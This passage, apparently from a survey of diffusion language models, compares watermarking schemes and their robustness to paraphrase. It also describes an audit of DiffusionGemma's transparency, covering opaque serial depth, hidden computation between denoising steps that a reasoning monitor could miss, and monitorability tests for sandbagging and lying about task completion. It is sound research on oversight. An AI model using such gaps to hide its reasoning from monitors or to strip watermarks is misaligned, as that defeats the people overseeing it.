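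LLaDA's usual order is less extreme. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *DMark* that when LLaDA answered questions in blocks of 32 tokens, 67% of its tokens were generated after the token immediately before them was already in place. If the sampler could mark only that share of the 200-token text, the expected number of green tokens would drop from 80 to about 70, and $z$ would drop to about 3.3.

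Wu and colleagues also tried the 2023 watermark on LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream, applying it wherever the preceding token was available. They detected between 49.6% and 71.2% of watermarked texts at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts.

Forcing the model to write from left to right, one token at a time, would solve the problem at the cost of its speed.

### Averaging over undecided neighbours

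Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, use the model's prediction for a masked neighbour in place of the missing token. Let $G(u,v)$ be 1 if token $v$ is green after token $u$, and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be the model's prediction for the current position, and $p_{\text{left}}$ and $p_{\text{right}}$ its predictions for the neighbours. The watermarked prediction is

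$$q(v) \propto p(v)\,\exp\left(\delta\left[\sum_u p_{\text{left}}(u)\,G(u,v) + \sum_u p_{\text{right}}(u)\,G(v,u)\right]\right).$$

The first sum is the probability that $v$ will turn out to be green. The second is the probability that $v$ will make the next token green.

Suppose "neural" is a candidate for the middle of a three-word phrase. For the word on the left, the model gives "deep" a probability of 70% and "the" 30%, and "neural" is green only after "deep". The word on the right is already set to "network", which is green after "neural". The sums are 0.7 and 1, so with $\delta = 4$ the sampler multiplies the weight of "neural" by about 900. For a typical alternative, with both sums at 0.25, the factor is about 7.

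Once the left neighbour is in place, the first sum is 0 or 1 and gives the same boost as the 2023 watermark. The detector still only counts green tokens. For a hash that depends on several neighbours, Gloaguen and colleagues average over the possible hash values, weighting each by its probability.

They derived the rule by maximizing the expected share of green tokens while limiting how far each prediction may move, measured by KL divergence. Enforcing that limit worked much worse than using a fixed $\delta$. They explain this with the example of a position where two words are equally likely and equally good. Always choosing the green one doesn't reduce quality, but it counts as a large change under the KL limit.

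The tests of the method used 600 prompts, with answers of 150 to 300 tokens and a random filling order. The "partial" rows below show results from applying the 2023 watermark only where the preceding token is known. The accuracy column shows the average over six benchmarks.

| Model and watermark | Detected at 1% false positives | Perplexity | GPT-4o's quality score (out of 10) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
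| LLaDA, none | – | 4.8 | 8.95 | 59.4 |
| LLaDA, partial | 63% | 6.9 | 8.48 | 55.5 |
| LLaDA, averaged | 99% | 6.7 | 8.43 | 56.0 |
| Dream, none | – | 7.0 | 8.45 | 50.4 |
| Dream, partial | 49% | 9.7 | 7.95 | 35.8 |
| Dream, averaged | 99% | 10.2 | 7.76 | 50.1 |

Gloaguen and colleagues seem to understate the effect on quality when they call it minimal. Perplexity rose by more than 40% on both models, and LLaDA's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 65.0 to 55.1. Dream's MMLU score didn't fall.

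In texts of about 300 tokens, detection stayed strong until edits had deleted or replaced around 30% of the words. The watermark held up better when a language model chose replacements that suited the context, probably because averaging also favours words that are green after likely alternatives. Paraphrasing, or translating into Chinese and back, weakened the signal considerably, though using longer texts recovered some of it.

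The watermark became stronger when LLaDA used fewer steps. The method assumes that the model draws all the words from its current predictions, which is more accurate when the model commits many words at once. Detection also reached 99% when a version of Dream filled a gap between two fixed passages.

### DMark's backward lists

DMark uses only the most likely word at a missing position. If the model gives three candidates probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, DMark uses the first candidate's green list and is wrong 60% of the time, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues' method averages over all three.

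DMark also uses tokens to the right. When the next token is already in place, the sampler can compute which choices for the current position would make that token green. Wu and colleagues call this set the backward green list. A candidate gets one boost for being on the ordinary green list and another for being on the backward green list.

The next table gives the percentage of 200-token texts detected at a 1% false positive rate. The first figure in each cell is for continuing news-style web text, and the second is for answering questions.

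| Method | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 watermark where possible | 49.6 / 65.0 | 71.2 / 63.6 | 54.4 / 59.5 |
| With guessed predecessors | 54.2 / 76.0 | 76.8 / 77.6 | 70.3 / 79.3 |
| With backward lists | 74.2 / 88.0 | 87.6 / 86.2 | 82.0 / 85.6 |
| With both | 92.0 / 99.2 | 96.8 / 99.0 | 97.2 / 99.5 |

Backward lists helped more than guesses did, but reliable detection required both. These results don't show whether DMark is better than averaging, because the two studies used different prompts, filling orders and settings.

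The full method used $\delta = 2$. Lowering $\delta$ to 1 reduced LLaDA's perplexity on continued text from 4.0 to 2.9, but it also reduced detection from 92.0% to 27.6%. Raising $\delta$ to 5 increased detection to 100% and perplexity to 7.6.

After random edits to 10% of the tokens, the full method caught at least 95% of texts at the same false-positive rate. After edits to 20%, it caught 84% to 88%. Paraphrasing lowered detection further, to 72.6% with Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, and to 51.2% with GPT-5-nano. The 2023 watermark caught 29.6% and 17.0% of the same paraphrases, respectively.

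*LR-DWM* (2026) also boosts tokens according to whichever neighbours are available on either side, and reports negligible extra time and memory. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) addresses cases where a random green list leaves every plausible word for a position red. It divides the vocabulary into four bands, learned from earlier decoding runs, so that plausible words for the same position tend to fall into different bands. The secret key and the context then determine which band is green. The method also predicts how each choice would affect its neighbours, so the sampler may pick a red word that is likely to make both neighbours green.

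### Fixed splits and position rules

A watermark that ignores neighbouring words works on text written in any order. The simplest, Unigram, divides the vocabulary into green and red words once and uses that division throughout. Gloaguen and colleagues tested its detector with 100 different keys on 10,000 unmarked texts. The false-positive rate should have been 1% but was 17% for the worst key, compared with 1.7% for their own method. If many common words happen to be green, much ordinary writing looks watermarked. An attacker can also work out the fixed division from enough marked text, then remove or forge the watermark.

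PatternMark, which Chen, Wu and colleagues presented in *A Watermark for Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2024), predates the watermarks designed for diffusion language models. They tested it on models including ProteinMPNN, which designs proteins. PatternMark also divides the vocabulary once, but favours a sequence of groups, such as one half of the vocabulary at odd positions and the other half at even ones. The detector counts how often this pattern appears. Gloaguen and colleagues found that their method was easier to detect than PatternMark or Unigram at the same text quality.

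*dgMARK* (Hong and No, 2026) uses a similar odd-even rule without boosting any token. It commits the model's most confident proposal that satisfies the rule, rather than the most confident overall, and breaks the rule only if no proposal satisfies it. A position whose proposal breaks the rule stays masked for now, and the model may propose a different token there later.

Hong and No stress that dgMARK never changes the model's probabilities directly, but they acknowledge that it can change the final text. When the sampler draws words at random, discarding a proposal and drawing again favours words that satisfy the rule, much as boosting their probabilities would. This may be why dgMARK's signal is stronger with random sampling than with greedy sampling, which always proposes the most likely word.

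An optional lookahead tries several candidates and picks the one that leaves the most rule-obeying proposals for the next step. The table shows results for LLaDA 1.5 on texts of 200 to 256 tokens, with detection at a 1% false positive rate. The 2023 watermark could use every predecessor here because Hong and No had the model write left to right.

| Watermark | Greedy: perplexity | Greedy: detected | Random: perplexity | Random: detected |
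|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | – | 4.21 | – |
| 2023 watermark, $\delta = 2$ | 5.02 | 97.3% | 6.38 | 98.8% |
| PatternMark, $\delta = 3$ | 5.86 | 91.6% | 7.69 | 96.0% |
| dgMARK | 4.44 | 92.0% | 5.27 | 100% |
| dgMARK, three-way lookahead | 4.75 | 99.5% | 5.40 | 100% |

With greedy sampling, dgMARK barely changed the original LLaDA's scores on general knowledge and school mathematics, but it lowered the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 42.7 to 28.0. Code often allows only one sensible next token, so a watermark has few harmless choices. Smaller blocks weaken dgMARK by giving the sampler fewer positions to choose from. With greedy sampling, detection fell from 92.0% with blocks of 32 tokens to 74.1% with blocks of eight.

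Deleting one word shifts every later token between odd and even positions, which turns matches into mismatches. Hong and No therefore calculate a z-score for each window of eight tokens and average the squares, so that an unusually low number of matches is also evidence of the watermark. Their detector still worked after random edits to 40% of the tokens. Paraphrasing weakened dgMARK and the other watermarks they tested.

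False positives need more study. Alternating between odd and even positions should cancel most of Unigram's bias, because a common word matches the rule at only about half of its positions. But on story prompts at $z = 4$, the detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of unmarked texts for LLaDA 1.5 and 0.7% for Dream, compared with about 0.003% expected under a normal distribution. These rates represent only one or two texts per model, since each was tested on at most 300. Repetition could be the cause, because when a phrase with an even number of tokens repeats, each token matches or breaks the rule the same way every time.

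### Watermarks that preserve average probabilities

In *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, Bagchi, Bhimaraju and colleagues (2025) hide the watermark in the random numbers that the sampler uses to choose words. A secret key and the position in the text determine a number $r$ between 0 and 1 for each word in the vocabulary. The sampler picks the word with the largest $r^{1/p}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that word.

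Suppose two words have probabilities $p$ of 0.7 and 0.3, and their random numbers $r$ are 0.5 and 0.9. The values of $r^{1/p}$ are 0.37 and 0.70, so the sampler picks the less likely word. Averaged over all possible random numbers, it still picks the first word 70% of the time. The chosen words tend to have high values of $r$, which the detector can recompute from the key. The detector averages $-\ln(1-r)$ over the text, which gives about 1 for unmarked text and a higher value for marked text.

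In 1,000 tests on LLaDA, this method detected 96.0% of watermarked texts at a 2.3% false-positive rate. Perplexity rose only from 10.4 to 10.7, but the quality score given by GPT-4 fell from 8.33 to 7.60. A green-list watermark adapted to LLaDA reduced quality less, scoring 8.04, but detected 94.0% of watermarked texts at a 2.8% false-positive rate.

A watermark that preserves average probabilities shouldn't harm quality. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) distinguishes preserving the probability of each token from the stricter guarantee of preserving the probability of the whole response. Bagchi and colleagues' proof covers the choice of tokens at each denoising step.

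The random numbers for a position don't change across steps. LLaDA would normally make a fresh random draw some time after remasking an unlikely word, but with this watermark the same numbers tend to bring the same word back. The numbers also repeat at regular intervals along the text, which could favour the same words repeatedly. Either effect might explain the lower quality score.

The repetition lets the detector try every possible starting point, which helps when the opening is missing. Bagchi and colleagues leave better alignment for other kinds of edits to future work. An insertion in the middle would misalign everything after it, and a thorough paraphrase would replace the words that carry the signal.

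Gloaguen and colleagues tested two earlier watermarks of this kind on LLaDA. One takes its random numbers from preceding tokens and has the same gaps as the 2023 watermark. The other uses positions instead, but it was also much harder to detect than their own method. They attribute this to LLaDA's low temperature, which leaves the random numbers little influence over word choice.

### Detection without a watermark

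Without a watermark, a detector has to rely on the writing itself. Many detectors run the text through an autoregressive model and measure how predictable each token is from those before it. Text from an autoregressive model tends to be evenly predictable, while human writing varies more between predictable and surprising passages, a variation researchers call burstiness.

A diffusion model can choose a word because it fits the words after it, even if the words before it make it unlikely. In the example about the sky, the sampler chose "Air" when "scatters blue light" was already in place. A left-to-right detector scores "Air" with nothing before it, so the word looks less predictable than it was to the diffusion model.

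In *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025), Tarım and Onan compared LLaDA with the autoregressive model LLaMA. Each model rephrased 500 texts and wrote 500 abstracts. In preliminary tests, detectors designed for autoregressive text missed far more of LLaDA's output than of LLaMA's. LLaDA's output often resembled human writing in perplexity and burstiness. Most of the study uses such measures as proxies for detector performance, so it provides less evidence about the error rates of particular detectors.

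The sampler's settings may affect detection as much as the model does. In tests that Gloaguen and colleagues presented at a conference in 2026, LLaDA's unwatermarked text had a perplexity of roughly 4.8 when positions were filled in random order and roughly 2.9 when the most certain positions were filled first. A detector that flags predictable text should catch the second kind more easily, so testing it with only one filling order could make it seem much better or worse than it would be in practice.

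### Google and Inception

Neither Google nor Inception appears to have disclosed a watermark for its diffusion models. Google has deployed SynthID-Text, a watermark for autoregressive models, at scale. SynthID-Text derives its random numbers from preceding tokens, so it would have the same problem inside a DiffusionGemma canvas.

Averaging over neighbours might suit DiffusionGemma better, because the network predicts every position at each step. But the sampler can withdraw a token after choosing neighbouring tokens to match it. It also accepts the most certain tokens first, which are the hardest to watermark without harming quality.

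Anyone who runs DiffusionGemma can easily avoid a watermark in the sampler, just as they can avoid the decoding defences. A watermark in the weights would be harder to avoid. GaussMark, for example, adds a little random noise to some of a model's weights, and its detector checks whether a text fits that noise. The detector needs the text's log-probability, which LLaDA can't compute exactly, so Gloaguen and colleagues used an estimate from a single pass instead. With that change, GaussMark was harder to detect than their own watermark at the same text quality.

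Inception has more control because it runs Mercury's sampler itself. A watermark would work best on long answers and be much harder to add to code completions, which are often short and leave little choice of wording.

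## The DiffusionGemma transparency audit: interpretability without next-token order

Filters, watermarks and detectors examine the text a model produces. Developers also want to know how the model arrived at that text, and the simplest way is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Some signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test, often appear only in this reasoning. DiffusionGemma can write out its reasoning, but between denoising steps it also passes vectors that nobody can read directly.

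In June 2026, Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an audit of this problem, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*. They distinguish two kinds of transparency. A model has variable transparency if people can understand snapshots of its state, and algorithmic transparency if they can use those snapshots to work out how it reached its answer. The audit tests variable transparency with benchmarks but relies on case studies for algorithmic transparency.

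### What passes from one step to the next

Each step passes on the canvas of 256 tokens and one self-conditioning vector per position. The network represents every token in its vocabulary by a vector called an embedding. The self-conditioning vector for position $i$ is the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the network's predictions:

$$s_i = \sum_v p_i(v)\, e_v,$$

where $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at that position and $e_v$ is its embedding. If the model gives "Monday" a probability of 60% and "Tuesday" 40%, the vector lies between the two embeddings, slightly closer to "Monday". At the next step, a small network transforms this vector and adds it to the embedding of whatever token is on the canvas.

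When the sampler rejects a prediction, it puts a random token on the canvas, but the vector still carries the model's predictions for that position. Someone who reads only the canvas will see noise in places where the model already has a good prediction.

### Opaque serial depth

To judge how serious this is, Engels and colleagues used a measure that Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah had proposed three months earlier in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). It treats a neural network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from an input to an output, so operations that can run in parallel do not add depth. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one.

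Several circuits can compute the same function $f$, so the definition uses the shallowest:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \text{length}(P),$$

where $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $f$, and $P$ is a path through it. The size limit excludes a giant lookup table, which would be shallow but impossibly large.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest serial computation between two points that people can read. An autoregressive model produces a readable token after each pass, so its opaque depth is that of a single pass, however long it reasons. If a problem requires more consecutive operations than one pass allows, the model has to produce intermediate tokens that people can read. This is the main theoretical reason to expect written reasoning to be informative on hard problems.

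Each finished canvas in DiffusionGemma is readable, but the vectors passed between steps may not be, and the model's upper bound depends on whether they are. Engels and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma's bound is 608,016 (28.6 times as high) if the vectors are unreadable and 23,571 (1.1 times as high) if they are readable.

The higher figure assumes the maximum of 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, so a more typical ratio would be about seven to ten. The bounds are also rough, because the automatic calculator that produced them counts a sorting operation used only for efficiency. That may be why the larger Gemma 4 31B, which lacks that operation, has a bound of only 13,750. Depth also measures how much hidden computation a model could do, which may be far more than it does.

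### Reducing the vectors to a few words

Whether 28.6 or 1.1 is the better figure depends on what the vectors contain. Engels and colleagues tested this by removing most of the information in them. At every step and position, they kept the probabilities of only the most likely tokens, spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, and built the vector from the altered probabilities.

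Suppose the model gives "red" 70%, "blue" 20% and "dark" 2%, and splits the remaining 8% among thousands of other tokens. A cutoff of 3% keeps "red" and "blue" and spreads the other 10% evenly. No position can keep more than 33 tokens at that cutoff, and most would keep far fewer.

The audit tested the altered model on coding, competition mathematics and graduate-level science, with thinking turned on. Keeping the top eight tokens, or every token with a probability above 0.03, was enough to match the unaltered model's performance. So on average, these tasks do not require any information in the vectors beyond a few tokens per position, though individual problems could be exceptions.

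A short list of words could still be a code that people don't understand, so the researchers also ran the model on 800 prompts from real conversations and compared the surviving tokens with the finished text. A token counted as explained if it matched a final token within ten positions of its own, or if it was among the 50 tokens closest in meaning to one of those final tokens.

With the 0.03 cutoff, this explained more than 85% of the tokens even in the first steps. Many tokens remained unexplained with the top eight, especially in late steps, when the model is often nearly certain of one word and the other seven are close to arbitrary. Engels and colleagues suspect that these are noise but cannot rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

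The matching rule accepts up to 50 neighbours for each of 21 positions, or up to about a thousand different tokens, so common words and punctuation will often match by chance. Comparing the tokens with the finished text of an unrelated response would show how often that happens.

### One word per position

Performance tended to fall when the researchers kept fewer tokens in each vector. A follow-up study in August 2026 traced most of this loss to the sampler. With less information in the vectors, the model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. The follow-up used 96 steps instead of 48, higher temperatures and a stricter limit on how much uncertainty the sampler accepts at each step. With these settings, the model performed well even when each vector kept only the most likely token.

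This strengthens the case that the vectors are readable. But the extra steps may have helped the model make up for the lost information, so the result does not show that the vectors have no effect at normal settings.

The follow-up also found tasks in which the less likely words mattered. In one, the model picked a letter and then wrote the letter three places later in the alphabet. It normally chose G and J. When the researchers raised the probability of H in the vector but kept G most likely, the second answer changed from J to K one step later. Raising several letters at once increased the probability of each corresponding answer more often than chance would predict, so the model was processing several possibilities in parallel. The researchers found no such effect in tasks that involved multiplying by three or taking an absolute value.

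That experiment depended on an intervention, but a similar effect occurred without one when the model wrote a word-by-word palindrome. It first settled on "All leaves fall when leaves fall all." Over several steps, "All for one and one for all" gained probability and replaced it. Removing the second phrase from the vectors while it was still less likely could prevent the switch. In both cases, the vectors held a mixture of ordinary words, which people can read if they look beyond the top prediction.

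### Can a monitor tell what the model is doing?

Readable snapshots are useful for safety only if they help someone detect misbehaviour. Engels and colleagues therefore measured monitorability, or how well an observer can infer relevant facts about a model's behaviour from what it writes. They gave DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 an existing set of public tests. In some, the researchers add a hint to a question, see whether it changes the answer, and check whether a monitor can tell from the response if the hint had an effect. In others, a problem can be solved only with certain known theorems, and the monitor looks for signs that the model used one.

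The monitor did about equally well on both models when it read the reasoning and the answer, but the comparison covers only six of the 12 datasets. The researchers left out five because at least one model did not react enough to the change in the prompt. One of these tests whether a model deliberately answers badly when a prompt threatens it with deletion for showing dangerous knowledge. A sixth dataset tests whether a model lies about having completed a task, and the researchers left it out because DiffusionGemma never lied about this. The remaining datasets involve hints, user opinions and named theorems, so the comparison provides little evidence about deliberate deception.

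DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter reasoning than Gemma 4 on every test, and developers cannot set the length for either model. Earlier research found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so the shorter reasoning probably made DiffusionGemma harder to monitor. It might be slightly easier to monitor than Gemma 4 if both wrote equally long reasoning.

A more serious limitation is that the tests do not show how well a monitor could follow reasoning that fits within a single canvas. The responses ran over many canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, so a monitor can follow the reasoning from one canvas to the next.

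### Reasoning out of order

Within a canvas, several things can happen that an autoregressive model cannot do. For example, the padding in the unused part of the canvas settles first, so it shows roughly how long a response will be before the model has worked out what to say. The expected length at step $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_t[L] = \sum_i \left(1 - p_t^{(i)}\right),$$

where $p_t^{(i)}$ is the probability that position $i$ holds padding. Each position adds the probability that it holds a real token. When the researchers asked for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis, the model was nearly certain after one step that everything beyond position 55 would be padding. The answer came to 50 tokens.

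DiffusionGemma can also correct an answer after filling in the reasoning that comes later in the text. The researchers asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told the model to give its answer before its reasoning. At step 4 the likeliest answer was 9, which would be right only if 400 counted. Over the next three steps the model filled in its reasoning, and the answer changed to 8. An autoregressive model would have had to commit to a number before writing the reasoning. But sometimes an early answer in DiffusionGemma and the words around it become so likely that later reasoning does not change them.

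The same example shows what the researchers call smearing. At step 3, the model's predictions were still split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer. A second digit would push all the later words one place to the right, so the predictions were a roughly equal mixture of two versions of the sentence. In a simpler form of smearing, the model predicts that a word will appear but not exactly where. When it wrote a function to check brackets, the word "bracket" was likely at several neighbouring positions before its position settled. Smearing did not appear in a number sequence in which each term depends on the one before, because the model could not predict far enough ahead.

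The most worrying case for monitoring involved a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers. The model had to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3, but it still needed the real number to calculate the next term. In successful runs, it often wrote the 3, used it to work out the later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". A reader would need the saved intermediate predictions to see this step in the reasoning, because it is missing from the finished text.

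Brown-Cohen and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They warned that a readable state is only a snapshot of a computation, and that written reasoning might lose its explanatory value in text diffusion models even if their opaque serial depth is similar.

### Answers that settle before their reasoning

The order of the text can also mislead readers when the reasoning comes before the answer, because the model may have settled the answer first and filled in the reasoning afterwards.

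To look for this, the August follow-up replaced part of the reasoning with random tokens, kept them there at every step, and measured how often the answer changed. It also recorded the step after which the answer normally stopped changing. The problems included trick questions, counting, hard arithmetic and multi-step questions.

On easier problems, the answer tended to settle early and stay the same when the researchers damaged the reasoning. On harder problems, it settled later and depended more on the reasoning. The researchers also grouped the problems by how much the damage affected the answer. Where it had little effect, the model was typically confident in the answer before it was confident in the reasoning. Where it had a larger effect, the model typically became confident in the answer only once the reasoning was in place.

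Autoregressive models can also write reasoning that played no part in the answer, but an observer can't detect this from the order of their tokens because the answer always comes last. An observer who has DiffusionGemma's intermediate steps gets an extra clue from the order in which the reasoning and the answer appeared.

This evidence is imperfect because DiffusionGemma learned to remove random tokens as noise during training. It may have worked out the answer afresh, without the damaged reasoning. The experiment shows when the model can answer without that text, but the model may still use it in a normal run.

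### A prediction of less readable reasoning

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, are more pessimistic. Their paper *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in September, proposes a stricter rule for which intermediate states count as readable. A state qualifies only if the model learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text or code, and if later changes don't add new kinds of output or make the model treat the output as a different kind of data.

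By this rule, LLaDA and Dream have low opaque depth because they pass only tokens and masks between steps. DiffusionGemma has high opaque depth because its vectors have no clear counterpart in anything people write. Being able to decode the vectors doesn't change this, because the rule is meant to classify a design before training.

The disagreement with the audit is therefore partly about method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested judging whether a state is readable either by testing whether observers can answer questions from it or by considering what training encouraged the model to put there. Engels and colleagues relied mostly on tests, while Sheffield and colleagues reason from the training. Both groups can be right about DiffusionGemma if its vectors are readable today but nothing guarantees that a similar model's would be.

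Sheffield and colleagues also expect diffusion models to produce "substantially less-legible reasoning" than autoregressive ones, even if only tokens pass between steps. The reasoning happens across the whole text at once, and the intermediate states may look garbled. They expect the difference to grow if developers train these models with a lot of reinforcement learning. They doubt that reading a model's internal states can fully replace readable reasoning, and predict that this approach will work less well as models grow.

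They offer no measurements for these predictions, and the monitorability tests suggest the opposite for one fairly small model. But Engels and colleagues warn that their results may not last. They attribute much of DiffusionGemma's transparency to its particular design and training, because building the vectors from word embeddings pushes their content towards words. More reinforcement learning or a larger canvas could change that. Inception's Mercury 3, a much larger commercial model, would be a useful test, but its weights are private.

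Sheffield and colleagues consider also counting a state as unreadable if the model produces too much text at once. They think a sentence per pass would be acceptable but 10,000 tokens would be concerning, and DiffusionGemma's canvas falls between the two. They also mention an argument against such a limit, that a model able to pass on only a few tokens would be under more pressure to pack hidden information into them.

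### Tools that carry over from Gemma

The audit mostly examined what passes between steps. The follow-up also tested whether tools for studying what happens inside a step still work after the conversion from Gemma 4.

The researchers trained probes to recognize 56 concepts in Gemma 4's hidden states, such as whether a text is clickbait, and applied them to DiffusionGemma without retraining them. The probes mostly still worked, both when the network processed text from left to right and when it used the words on both sides. Probes trained on DiffusionGemma's two-sided states did slightly better, although the model's additional training might explain the difference.

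Steering adds a direction to a model's hidden states to push its output towards a concept such as happiness. For 11 tasks, the researchers calculated directions from Gemma 4 and applied them to DiffusionGemma. A blinded judge could usually tell text steered towards the concept from text steered away from it.

They also tested the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a hidden state is likely to lead to. For a hidden state $h$ in layer $\ell$, it calculates a score for every word,

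$$\text{scores} = W_U\, \bar{J}_\ell\, h.$$

The matrix $\bar{J}_\ell$ describes how small changes in layer $\ell$ affect the final layer, averaged over ordinary text, and $W_U$ converts the result into word scores. Lenses fitted to Gemma 4 largely worked on DiffusionGemma. On some problems, the lens detected a concept at a position earlier in the text than the word that prompted it, which a causal mask would make impossible.

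These results are somewhat surprising because the hidden states changed considerably, increasingly so in later layers, yet the directions that the tools depend on seem to have survived. The results also ease the earlier worry that a classifier fitted to left-to-right states would fail on states computed while the canvas is open. But the probes were tested on ordinary texts, not on an open canvas, which contains random tokens.

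The logit lens, a related tool, skips $\bar{J}_\ell$ and converts a hidden state directly into word scores. Engels and colleagues used the same idea to decode the vectors between steps but struggled to make it work on the layers within a step.

### LLaDA's unusual hidden states

In DiffusionGemma, the vectors passed between steps are hard to interpret, but the inside of the network still resembles Gemma 4. LLaDA passes only tokens and masks between steps, which anyone can read. However, its developers trained it from scratch, and its hidden states are unlike those of familiar models, which makes them hard to interpret.

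In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) compared LLaDA with Llama 3.1 8B, which has nearly the same architecture. Each hidden state is a list of numbers, and they call each place in the list a channel. One channel in LLaDA has an extremely high value at every position in roughly the first half of the layers. When they removed it, LLaDA's accuracy on a small set of school math problems fell from 83% to zero, and the model wrote one word over and over. Removing Llama's strongest channel lowered its accuracy only from 83% to 79%.

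LLaDA's early layers are also almost identical to one another, whereas in autoregressive models the later layers are usually more redundant. Dream shows almost the same pattern as its parent, Qwen2.5, so conversion seems to preserve much of a model's internal organization.

To test whether diffusion training causes the difference, Conzelmann and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models that differed only in training objective. Average similarity among the first four layers was 0.88 in the diffusion model and 0.82 in the autoregressive one. Among the last four, it was 0.79 and 0.83, respectively. Diffusion training therefore seems to make early layers more redundant. The comparison doesn't show what causes the dominant channel, because the small diffusion model lacks one. The researchers think such channels appear only in larger models.

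A dominant channel can distort comparisons of hidden states by direction. Suppose two states each have a value of 10 in that channel, and the rest of each state has length 3 and is unrelated to the other. Their cosine similarity is $100/109$, or about 0.92, so they look nearly the same even though they share only that channel. A direction found by subtracting one average state from another is less affected, because a constant value cancels out.

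*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) found that refusals in LLaDA depend on roughly a single direction in its hidden states. This direction is detectable even at positions before the request, but it does not reliably transfer to Llama 3. That result is little evidence about diffusion, because LLaDA and Llama 3 share no weights. DiffusionGemma inherited its weights from Gemma 4, so directions were much more likely to transfer between those two models.

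### Sparse autoencoders and the timing of features

A sparse autoencoder looks for the concepts in a hidden state without knowing them in advance. It learns to rebuild each hidden state $x$ from a small number of features,

$$x \approx \sum_j h_j v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a feature's direction and $h_j$ its strength, which is zero for most features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something people recognize, such as a topic or a tone.

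In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained such autoencoders on LLaDA and Dream. They could collect hidden states from masked positions or from filled ones, a choice that does not arise with autoregressive models, and they tried both. They also had to steer the model at every denoising step instead of during a single left-to-right pass.

Steering often worked better in diffusion models than in comparable autoregressive models. In the deepest layer tested, Dream scored 0.38 on a measure that combines the strength of the concept with the fluency of the text, compared with −0.02 for Qwen2.5. In one middle layer, Qwen2.5 scored slightly higher than Dream, at 0.14 to 0.11. The comparison somewhat favours diffusion models, because the researchers could intervene on the same positions over 30 steps.

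In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) found that steering equally at every step damages the text. They tracked when features for topic, sentiment and style became active in four diffusion models. In MDLM, a small masked model, half of the change in topic features happened within the first 2% of steps, while sentiment features took 23% of steps to reach the same point. In LLaDA, topic features developed gradually. In Dream, all three kinds appeared only in the last quarter of steps, which Zhou and colleagues think reflects its autoregressive origins. Steering mainly while a feature was forming gave a better balance between control and quality.

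Timing measured for one kind of feature may not apply to another. Refusals usually form in the earliest steps, so an intervention timed to Dream's topic features would probably come too late to influence them.

Finding a concept in the hidden states also doesn't mean that a developer can control it. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, trained probes to predict whether code from six diffusion models would pass its tests. For DiffuCoder, the probe ranked a working program above a faulty one for the same problem 84.2% of the time, in a comparison that covered only 19 problems. The model's own confidence did so 83.8% of the time, so the probe added almost nothing.

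Steering towards correct code lowered DiffuCoder's success rate from 43.3% to 38.8%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 29.8%. Miglani and colleagues suggest that programs fail for too many different reasons for a single direction to fix them. Unsafe answers may also have too many different causes for a single direction to fix.

### Which methods need changing

Some researchers have started to build tools around the denoising process instead of adapting older ones. The method in *TRE* (2026) detects hallucinations, or made-up facts. At each step, it divides tokens into those still hidden, those just revealed and those revealed earlier, then tracks the model's uncertainty over time. *DeMTS* (2026) treats the whole denoising run as a set of time series and also looks at how the tokens affect one another. Work on the internal mechanisms of masked models is at an earlier stage,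 and *Induction in Both Directions* (July 2026) still described it as emerging.

For the established methods, the necessary changes range from small adjustments to a new kind of record:

| Method | What to change for a diffusion model |
|---|---|
| Reading the model's reasoning | Save the predictions at each step, since the finished text can leave out words the model used and hide the order in which it settled them |
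| Opaque serial depth | Decide whether everything that passes between steps is readable, and count all the steps together if it isn't |
| Probes | Test them on unfinished text and at different steps, and compare them with the model's own confidence |
| Steering | Choose which steps and positions to change, ideally while the relevant feature is forming |
| Jacobian lens | Average over effects on earlier positions as well as later ones |
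| Sparse autoencoders | Train on text with different amounts of masking, and choose between masked and filled positions |
| Comparing hidden states | Check for a dominant channel, especially in a model trained from scratch |
| Hallucination detectors | Follow uncertainty across steps, because there is no single next token to examine |

If the predictions were saved, a monitor that read the likeliest word at every position and step would have to read 12 times as much text as the user receives, assuming 12 steps per canvas. Engels and colleagues suggest removing duplicates and words similar to the final text. That would shorten the record considerably, but it could also delete the 3 that turned into "Gold", because the surrounding text contains many other digits.
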